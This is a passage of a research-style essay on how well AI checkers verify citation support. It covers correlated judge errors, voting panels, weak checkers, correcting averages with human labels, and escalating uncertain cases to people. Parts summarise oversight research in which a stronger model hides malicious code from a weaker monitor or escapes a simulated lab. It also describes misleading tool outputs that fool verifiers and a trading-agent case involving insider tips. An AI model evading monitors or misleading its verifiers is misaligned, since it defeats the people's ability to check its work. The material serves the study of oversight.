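*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the second version, which uses only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. On 320 labelled responses, the published precision and recall imply that Gemini passed 35 of 68 ungrounded responses and GPT-5 passed 22. About 11 ungrounded responses would pass both judges if their errors were independent, and as many as 22 would if their errors overlapped completely. Adding a second developer's model protects competitors from a biased judge, but the number of ungrounded responses that pass both could still be anywhere in that range.

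Another grounding leaderboard, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), showed little favouritism. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, while o3-mini-high and a Llama model both ranked Gemini first. However, a judge that ranks its competitors fairly can still miss the errors they make.

### Would another developer's checker help?

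Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual advice to use a checker from a different model family than the generator. They had 15 downloadable models from five families judge claims in five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. They used both the models' yes-or-no answers and *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

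With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families again had a lower correlation, 0.35 compared with 0.42, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

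The benefit was so small because about half of the joint errors came from the formula's first term, $p_1p_2$, which doesn't depend on correlation. The comparison was also slightly biased against mixed pairs, because two families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. Without them, mixed pairs did about one percentage point better on joint acceptance than same-family pairs with the first type of probe, and no better with the second. That advantage disappeared when the researchers compared models of similar size. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

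This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that checkers from other model families help most. Both results can be right if being from the same family matters more when a checker judges an answer the other model wrote than when both models judge sentences neither wrote. The own-error effect in medical images fits this explanation. Using a checker from a different developer is therefore a sensible precaution with real generators, but how much it helps with citations is unknown.

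Changing the checker also does not fix misleading evidence. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examined software tools that report their results to an AI agent misleadingly, for example by hiding that a search was incomplete. The researchers kept the agent's false answer the same and changed only the tool's wording. The verifying models accepted the false answer in all 90 trials when the wording was misleading about scope, completeness or uncertainty, and in none when it was clear.

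In a follow-up with 46 false answers, verifiers from other companies rejected all 46 only when they were given the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct. Asking whether the answer was correct without giving them the facts didn't help. A support checker might be right to pass such a claim, since the misleading text does support it. A human rater who saw only that text would have the same difficulty.

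### Panels of checkers

A developer could also take a vote among many checkers. If the checkers erred independently, a majority of nine would be much more accurate than any one checker. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did the same task as an entailment classifier. The main test had 1,000 pairs of texts, each labelled by a hundred people, and the most common label for each pair counted as correct.

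The individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges with an average correlation of $\bar r$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

At a correlation of 0.391, nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

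The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although a developer would need labelled data to know which model was best. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlation. In each of the three most correlated pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

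All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges who all agreed would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time, so unanimity here is much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. Disagreement still helps find errors, since about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts were on pairs where the judges disagreed. But people would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 pairs to correct those errors, and would have missed the other 29. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so a panel might split less often on ordinary citations.

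Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people because the ten labels came from the same 100 that set the answer key, so most of the annotators could never be marked wrong on the same item. If nearly all of them overlooked the same word, their mistake would become the correct answer, and nine models that read the sentence properly would be marked as making correlated errors.

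The answer key also limits the measured correlation between human annotators' errors. With two possible labels, at least half of the annotators are right on every item by definition. If annotators are wrong 30% of the time on average, the correlation can't exceed 0.29, however similar their real mistakes are. This limit doesn't apply to the models, and all nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs.

The result for the models is more robust. The nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, which makes the answer key less doubtful. They were worth 2.0 on a different task with fixed correct answers, choosing the better of two responses. Kohli has good evidence that models share errors, but little evidence that people share fewer. The correlation between a person's errors and a model's matters more for escalation.

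Voting is also difficult with real citations because checkers differ greatly in strictness. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, five checkers read the same AI-written citations and flagged between about 3% and 18% of them as unsupported. Among three of the checkers, agreement on which citations to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means that two checkers flag exactly the same ones. Most of the extra flags from strict checkers were false alarms. The researchers argue that a majority vote still needs human labels to show whether its level of strictness is right.

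For oversight, flagging a claim when any checker on a panel rejects it makes more sense than taking a majority vote, since passing an unsupported claim is a worse error than rejecting a supported one. An unsupported claim then passes only if every checker misses it. This rule also raises more false alarms, because two checkers that each wrongly reject 10% of supported claims would together reject up to 20%.

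### Would a more accurate checker help?

A more accurate checker reduces both terms of the formula. But its errors may also be more like the generator's if the trend Goel and Kim report continues, so the gain could be smaller than we would expect from its accuracy alone. The table uses invented correlations and the earlier example, in which the first model accepts 10% of false claims.

| Change | Checker's false-pass rate | Correlation | False claims both accept |
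|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| Another developer's checker | 5% | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| A more accurate checker | 2.5% | 0.3 | 1.7% |
| More accurate, but more similar | 2.5% | 0.4 | 2.1% |

Halving the checker's false-pass rate would help unless the correlation between the two models' errors rose to about 0.47, nearly the highest value these error rates allow. An accurate checker also limits how many false claims can get past both models, because that number can't exceed the number the better model accepts.

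Gorbett and colleagues' experiments support this reply. When they replaced the models' answers with probes, joint acceptance of false claims fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The correlation between errors did not fall (it was 0.25 with the answers and 0.28 with the probes), so the improvement came almost entirely from accuracy. They also found that a more accurate probe was better at identifying false claims that two models had both accepted than a detector trained specifically to recognise shared errors.

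But the accuracy has to hold for the generator's own unsupported claims. Lu and colleagues' strongest models checked other model families' answers well but their own poorly. In the example with 1,000 possible claims, the false-pass rate was 5% on a general test but 25% on the claims the generator actually wrote. A better score on a general test may therefore be weak evidence that a checker catches the errors its generator makes.

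Developers can find some shared errors without human labels by asking models about a claim and its opposite separately. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, because at least one of the statements must be false. After correction for a tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset.

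The same logic works for support, because a consistent passage can't establish both a claim and its opposite. But it would miss the error in the Harrison example. A checker that uses outside information about his age would pass "he was 25" and reject "he was not 25". Those verdicts are consistent, but the quotation supports neither claim.

A narrower question may work better on such cases. Jin and colleagues had a model identify the visual detail that would distinguish an answer from a rival one, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. In the Harrison example, a developer could hide the claim and ask the checker to copy the words in the quotation that give his date of birth. Software could then confirm that those words appear in the quotation, so the checker's memory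 of his biography would not be enough to pass the claim.

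## Whether a checker weaker than the generator can be trusted

Developers often have to use a checker that is weaker than the generator. They can afford to check every claim only if the checker is a cheap model, and a company that has just trained its strongest model has no stronger model to check it with.

One argument for trusting a weaker checker is that checking is easier than generating. To write a cited claim, a generator has to search for sources, choose a passage, understand it and state what follows from it. A checker is given the claim and the passage and only has to compare them. Someone who couldn't find the right clinical guideline can still see whether a quotation mentions the twelfth week of pregnancy. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *JudgeBench*, arguing that more advanced models write more sophisticated responses and so need stronger judges. Which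 view is right depends on what the checker has to do beyond comparing two texts.

### Short passages and explicit statements

The argument works best when a short passage states the relevant fact outright. One test claim in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* is that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, but the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite sum. A checker can reject the claim by comparing "finite" with "infinite", without doing any calculus.

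The researchers built this test from AI-written overviews of 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of the cited claims. Eight models judged whether each of 624 citations supported its claim. Their F1 scores for the "supported" label ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the confidence intervals all overlapped, even though the most expensive model cost about 49 times as much as the cheapest. The researchers conclude that a developer doesn't need the most expensive judge.

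F1 treats both kinds of error alike, though. Only 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims. Those counts and the published F1 and kappa values are enough to estimate how many errors of each kind each model made.

| Judge | Cost relative to cheapest | F1 | Unsupported claims passed (of 509) | Supported claims rejected (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.65 | 12 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.72 | 49 | 22 |
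| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.71 | 25 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.67 | 71 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.71 | 53 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.67 | 10 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.73 | 13 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.75 | 15 | 37 |

The three most expensive models passed 10 to 15 unsupported claims each, while three of the five cheaper ones passed about 50 to 70. GPT-OSS-120B, another cheap model, also passed few unsupported claims, but only by rejecting nearly half of the supported ones. So some weaker checkers are good enough for this kind of test, but a developer can't identify them from F1 or price.

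Other results on short texts also favour weaker checkers. In Zhang and colleagues' study of clinical guidelines, DeepSeek's lightweight V4 Flash agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the models it judged included Claude Opus 5. Qwen3-32B, a small downloadable model, was the most accurate of Kohli's nine judges in the main test, and GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o-mini. Extra training can help small models further. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now often prefer a small model trained specifically for judging to a prompted frontier model.

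Checkers were much less reliable two years earlier. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven sets of human-labelled citations, on which even GPT-3.5 trained on the task reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%. Those models are obsolete, but their pattern of errors is still informative. Without task-specific training, GPT-4 scored 82% on questions with short claims and evidence and 59% on questions that experts had written about their own fields, where guessing would give about 50%.

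### Where comparing two texts is not enough

Some claims require inference across sources. Suppose a report cites one trial in which drug A lowered blood pressure by 8 points more than a placebo and another in which drug B lowered it by 6 points more, and concludes that drug A works better. Both numbers match their sources, but neither trial compared the two drugs, and the two trials' patients may have differed, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A checker that looks up each number separately will pass the conclusion.

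Other claims take specialist knowledge to check. Suppose the claim is that a trial showed a drug prevents strokes, and the quotation reads "hazard ratio 0.70 (95% CI 0.45–1.09)". The ratio suggests 30% fewer strokes, but a ratio of 1 means no difference, and the interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. A reader trained in statistics would notice this, while a weaker model may judge the claim supported based on the 0.70 alone.

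Recent tests show that scientific citations are harder to check. *RefVerifier* tested small models on 100 citations from scientific papers, and they judged 59% to 65% correctly. Their accuracy fell to between 52% and 58% when they had to work from the three passages that the paper's own tool ranked highest. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did better at every reasoning setting.

People also struggle with such claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so rejecting all of them would have scored 80%.

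The specialists did much better when they didn't have to find the evidence. Whenever an AI agent disagreed with the current label, it submitted evidence, and a specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. This fits a narrower version of the hopeful argument, that judging support is easy once someone has found the right evidence.

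Finding the evidence needed to check a claim can take as much work as writing the claim. Huang and colleagues' checker reads the whole report, plans searches, summarises the documents it finds, generates follow-up questions about each one, and repeats this until it has enough evidence. It was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than a general research agent adapted for checking. Such a checker does most of the generator's job, so a weak model loses most of the advantage of having an easier task.

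The generator may also select evidence to mislead. Suppose one trial of a memory supplement found a benefit and nine others found none. A generator claims that the supplement improves memory and quotes the positive trial. The quotation supports the claim, so even a highly capable checker should pass it if the checker follows the definition of support. Catching this error requires a separate check of how the generator chose its sources.

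Lastly, the checker may not have enough context. A generator might quote "unemployment rose to 6% in March" from a page whose heading identifies the figures as forecasts. Given only the quotation, any checker would pass the claim that unemployment rose. Li and colleagues analysed more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors and traced 26.8% to the model having seen only an extract of a web page that the human annotators had seen in full. Giving the checker more text, rather than using a stronger model, would help with these errors. Another 66% came from missing details or failing to summarise or draw an inference, which a stronger model might well avoid.

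### Finding the right entry

When checking numbers in papers written by AI agents, judging support is clearly easier than finding the evidence. One agent's paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. Once someone has found the entry for the right experiment, comparing the two numbers is trivial. But software that only searched for each reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, because most of them were actual values from the wrong place.

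Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that uses no language model at all. It works as follows:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper, *C*, with the words that label the value in the file, *E*, and computes the score

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

3. It repeats this for ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583.
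4. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered number.

For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The best match, an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. The best match for the result of 0.1000 was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify that result. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

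This simple program passed only 7 of the 53 unsupported claims, compared with 19 for Claude Opus 5.5, mostly because it passed fewer claims overall. On the 129 claims set aside for comparing methods, 89% of the claims each checker accepted were traceable (51 of 57 for the program and 91 of 102 for Opus 5.5). Most of the claims the program left uncertified were also traceable. The two checkers worked best together, since 51 of the 52 claims that both accepted were traceable. Opus 5.5 also relied on the program to find the candidate entries.

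Citations to web pages have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Cited but Not Verified*, researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models write research reports, then used a judging model to test the citations. Among the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

The gap between relevance and support widened when the agents searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that passed fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The paper's headline 42% drop is the average of these two falls in percentage points. Nearly all the pages were still relevant, so a checker that mistook a shared topic for support would have passed 99% of GPT-5.4's citations at the greatest search depth, when only 17% supported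 the claim.

The generators may not have caused all of the decline. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate it, but they don't name the judging model or report its error rate. The judge may have become less accurate as the reports became more complex. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a report with longer passages could score worse even if its citations were equally good.

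### What happens as the gap grows

Older research on weak supervisors gives only indirect evidence. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that strong models could improve when trained on labels from weaker ones. A student can therefore outperform its teacher, but a support checker's own verdict has to be right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge arguments by stronger ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes research of this kind as finding that oversight can work but breaks down when the gap in ability is too large. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* cites a less encouraging result from 2026, in which training against weak judges raised the scores those judges gave, but scores from stronger judges did not show the same improvement.

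Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the size of the gap matters. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to detect or stop the other, the "Houdini". Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. With ratings $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

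A Guard with the same rating as Houdini wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating in a game doesn't necessarily rise with its general ability. In the main debate experiment, a model judged a debate between two others over the answer to a question. Stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating them. In a game where Houdini hid malicious behaviour in code, stronger Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their hidden code worked. Working code from stronger models was no harder to detect.

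Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which in turn oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory. The rates fall as the gap grows.

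These percentages are weak evidence of how often a citation checker would be wrong, since none of the games involves judging whether a passage supports a claim, and the Houdinis were trying to win. But the debate result raises the question of whether a stronger generator's unsupported citations are harder to spot or just rarer. If they are only rarer, a fixed checker remains useful as generators improve. A developer could find out by running the same checker on successive generators and having people label a sample of the claims it passes.

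### Correcting an average with human labels

A weak judge can reverse a ranking, which is worse than adding noise to it. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80% of which are right. Model A gets the same 80% right plus another 5% of the questions, for a true score of 85%. Model B gets that 80% right plus another 15%, for 95%. On the other 20%, the judge rewards wrong answers. Model A gives the wrong answer on 15% of all questions and B on 5%, so the judge scores A at 95% and B at 85%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on such questions when every model gets right everything the judge does. A support checker should be less vulnerable because it has a passage to consult, but it could still penalise a better generator for sound inferences it can't follow.

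People can correct such errors in an average without labelling every claim. They label a random sample, and the developer adds the average difference between the human and checker verdicts to the checker's overall average. Let $h_i$ and $c_i$ be the human and checker verdicts on *n* labelled claims, with 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported", and let $c_j$ be the checker's verdicts on *N* other claims. The corrected estimate is

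$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - c_i).$$

Suppose a checker passes 82% of 10,000 claims. In a labelled sample of 200, people pass 140 (70%) and the checker passes 158 (79%). The checker's pass rate on the sample is 9 percentage points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 claims is 82% minus 9 points, or 73%. The correction can be large in practice. Hwang and colleagues' judging model was more lenient than researchers on 80 claims, and a developer using it would have to lower the measured rate of full support by about 22 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

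The corrected estimate is right on average even if the checker is poor, but a poor checker makes it imprecise. If people and the checker pass similar shares of claims and the correlation between their verdicts, *r*, is below 0.5, the correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels would on their own. A developer can avoid this by giving the checker less weight:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar c_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar c_{\text{labelled}}),$$

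where the bars are averages and λ sets the weight. If there are far more unlabelled claims than labelled ones, the variance of this estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_h\sigma_c + \lambda^2\sigma_c^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of the human and checker verdicts. The best weight is $\lambda = r\sigma_h/\sigma_c$, which reduces the variance to $\sigma_h^2(1-r^2)/n$. With human labels alone it would be $\sigma_h^2/n$. The checker therefore multiplies the value of each human label by at most

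$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

If *r* = 0.6, the limit is 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, so 200 labels are worth about 312. Without the adjusted weight, they would be worth about 250, assuming that people and the checker pass similar shares of claims. Running the checker on more claims can't raise the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better using only the two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. For Claude Opus 5.5 in the study of misattributed numbers, *r* was about 0.64, giving a factor of 1.7.

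*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several models and needs no human labels, but it assumes that the models' errors are independent after accounting for features such as item difficulty. This assumption is risky for checkers because models often make the same errors.

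### The limit for a judge no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit for a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For citation support, the theorem requires that:

- the human and checker verdicts are both yes or no, and the human verdict counts as correct;
- the labelled and unlabelled claims are random samples from the same source;
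- the method of estimation is unbiased; and
- the checker agrees with people on at least 50% of claims, but on no more than the share of the generator's claims that have support.

Under these conditions $r^2$ is at most 0.5, so each label is worth at most two. Dorner and colleagues use the last condition to define a judge that is no better than the model. For citations, this means the checker raises at least as many false alarms as it catches unsupported claims. Suppose 900 of a generator's 1,000 claims have support, and a checker flags all 100 unsupported claims and 100 supported ones. It agrees with people on 90% of claims, which equals the generator's share of supported claims. Then $r^2$ is about 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8.

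If checking is easier than writing, a weaker model may still agree with people more often than the generator writes supported claims. The theorem's limit then rises to 2/ε, where ε is the checker's error rate divided by the generator's. In the study of misattributed numbers, 25% of the labelled claims were unsupported and Opus 5.5 disagreed with people on 13%. That makes ε about 0.5 and the limit about 4, but the factor calculated from the correlation was only 1.7.

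As generators improve, a checker is less likely to escape the limit of two. The citations of today's research agents often fail, which leaves plenty of room for a checker to be more accurate than the agents. But if a future generator supports 95% of its claims, the limit applies to a checker that agrees with people 87% of the time. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no scores, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

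The same mathematics applies to people. If a developer uses crowd workers as a cheaper substitute for careful readers, and those workers are no more accurate than the generator, the workers' labels can at most double the value of the careful readers' labels.

All of these methods correct averages and leave individual verdicts unchanged. In the example with 10,000 claims, the checker passed 8,200, but the corrected estimate is that only 7,300 have support. At least 900 of the passed claims are likely to be unsupported, and the correction doesn't identify which ones. A checker that does little to improve an estimated average can still be excellent at finding errors. The checker that flagged 200 of 1,000 claims is subject to the limit of two, but a careful person who read only those 200 would find every unsupported claim.

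## Whether uncertain cases are the ones where people help

Escalating claims to people improves accuracy only if people are right on some claims the checker gets wrong and the checker's confidence is low on those claims in particular. The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment met both conditions. Two later experiments covered more kinds of tasks and found much less benefit.

### Opportunity and risk

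Shi and colleagues, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, separate the cases where people would correct a model from the cases where they would spoil its answer. The *opportunity* is the share of cases where people are right and the model is wrong. The *risk* is the share where people are wrong and the model is right. If *H* and *A* equal 1 when the human and AI answers are right and 0 when they are wrong,

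$$\Omega = P(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = P(H=0, A=1).$$

In the experiment, three people answered each question and their most common answer counted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same questions. Out of every 1,000 questions, the results were:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 (opportunity) | 625 |
| People wrong | 155 (risk) | 220 | 375 |
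| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

A perfect router picks the right answer whenever the model or people have it, so it would get 498 + 127 + 155 = 780 questions right. That is 127 more than the model alone and 155 more than people alone. The gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these differences, min(Ω, *R*).

The effect of an escalation rule depends on how many of the questions it sends to people are ones they would correct and how many are ones they would spoil. If every question went to people, they would correct 127 answers per 1,000 and spoil 155. A rule that escalated half of the 127 and a quarter of the 155 would produce a net gain of about 25 right answers per 1,000.

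People also have fewer opportunities to help when they make the same mistakes as the model. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, but this would have been 21.7% (0.625 × 0.347) if their errors had been independent. Still, people's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60). People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight sets of tasks, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. This is good evidence for keeping people involved even when a second model would score higher than they do.

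### Two experiments across many tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on 1,886 items, including exam questions, web searches, questions about long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and a group of more than 420 people recruited online provided three to five answers per item. The researchers left out one set of questions on which the model was 98.3% accurate, chose thresholds using 40% of the remaining items, and tested those thresholds on the other 952.

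The model was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best escalation rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four items. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a rule that always chose correctly between them would have reached only about 78%. The experiment was too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain from no gain. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

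Shi's team followed in October 2026 with 3,957 items in eight sets and 416 human raters. They chose tasks on which models make many mistakes. A perfect router would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. They then tried 260 combinations of task set, confidence score, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each combination, they picked the routing policy with the best test results, which biases the comparison in favor of routing. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or the model alone.

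That average is strict in one respect, because it compares each policy with whichever did better on that set of tasks, people or the model, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which that would be. On all the test questions together, the best policy for Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. That one-point gain is less than a tenth of the gain a perfect router would have achieved.

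Both experiments included factual questions that require web searches, which are the closest of their tasks to fact-checking. The results there were better:

| Model | Test questions | Model alone | People alone | Threshold on the model's confidence | Best rule tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 180 | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 240 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 85.0% | 86.2% |
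| Gemini 3 Flash | 240 | 89.2% | 80.4% | 88.3% | 89.6% |

On the 20 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people got nine right and the model got six, so sending those questions to people gained three correct answers. With Sonnet, the gain was 5 points, half of what a perfect router would have added. But the best rule for Sonnet also used people's confidence, so people had to answer every question first and the rule saved them no work. Gemini gained almost nothing from people, but on its own it outperformed Sonnet and people combined, so a developer using Sonnet would gain more by switching to Gemini than by hiring raters.

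### What confidence can find

A common measure of a confidence score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In Shi's experiment, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Using these scores to choose which answers people check is better than choosing at random, but it still misses many wrong answers and sends people many right ones.

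Xu and colleagues found scores as high as 0.81 on 191 items from eight sets of tasks. On the other three sets, which involved detecting deception, every score they tried was close to 0.5, and recalibration can't fix that.

Testing a score on mixed tasks can also make it look better than it is. GPT-5-mini was right on 87% of the search questions but only 19% of the very hard exam questions. A score that was high for all searches and low for all exam questions would separate right answers from wrong ones quite well overall, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which searches to review. A developer should therefore measure a citation checker's AUROC on citations alone, and preferably on one kind of source at a time.

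Even a good confidence score identifies only the cases where the model is likely to be wrong, and people may be wrong on those too. On the 11 exam questions in Xu's test where the model was least confident, the model and the human majority both got every one wrong. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which Sonnet's five answers were split. That low confidence was a good reason to ask people about different cultures, but not about reasoning puzzles. Among questions that only one side got right, people were right on 33 culture questions and Sonnet on 17, while Sonnet was right on 17 puzzles and people on 11.

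A threshold may send people very few questions. With Gemini, the threshold that worked best on the training questions sent people only 54 of the 3,163 test questions. Those 54 included 15 of the 418 cases in which people would have corrected the model.

### When assistance removes the benefit

AI assistance can raise people's accuracy and still make them less useful as a check. In one of Shi's conditions, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each. In another, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers.

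On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of the human majority fell from 36.7% without assistance to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's assistance. People did better with assistance on the questions that the models got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. But the share of all questions that Sonnet got wrong and the human majority got right fell from 12.7% to about 7%, which lowers the most that any router could gain by sending questions to people instead of Sonnet.

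In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after several insider tips, then told its manager that it had based the decision partly on the tips. The correct answer was that the message was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters said so. Three other raters saw a list of candidate answers that included an argument that the agent was hiding its real reasons, and all three called the message deceptive.

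The researchers did not show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. The assistants also had no web search, which probably made their help on factual questions unusually bad. But the fall is in the same direction as the result of Xu's experiment, in which people saw the model's two most likely answers. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

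### Why the earlier experiment came out better

The gain in the DeepMind experiment was 1.6 points, four times Xu's. The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Model | Human majority | Ratings per item | Items used to choose the threshold | Change from better single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | about 5.5 | the test items | +1.6 points |
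| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | up to 3 | separate items, by task group | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | 3 | separate items, all tasks together | −0.3 points on average |

The model's lead over people explains much of Xu's result. The lead was 19 points and the opportunity was 8.9%, so the risk was about 28%, and a rule had to be very selective to avoid doing harm. The lead can't explain Shi's result, because it was under 3 points there, smaller than in the DeepMind experiment.

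Choosing the threshold on the test items probably inflated the DeepMind gain a little. But Shi's team also used test results to pick the best policy for each combination and still found no average gain. The number of raters also matters, since a majority vote among three people usually helps less than one among five or six.

The most likely main cause is that the DeepMind model's confidence was more informative. Its developers had trained it for one task and took about 33 usable verdicts per sentence. Their threshold sent people about 47% of the model's errors and only 10% of its correct verdicts. Shi's team used general models, took five answers per question, and fitted each rule to many different tasks at once.

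The form of the task may also have helped. The DeepMind raters chose from five labels, but the researchers reduced these to "accurate" and "inaccurate" for the analysis, so any label that contradicted a wrong verdict counted as right. With an open question, a person can see that the model is wrong and still not know the right answer.

### How much of this applies to citations

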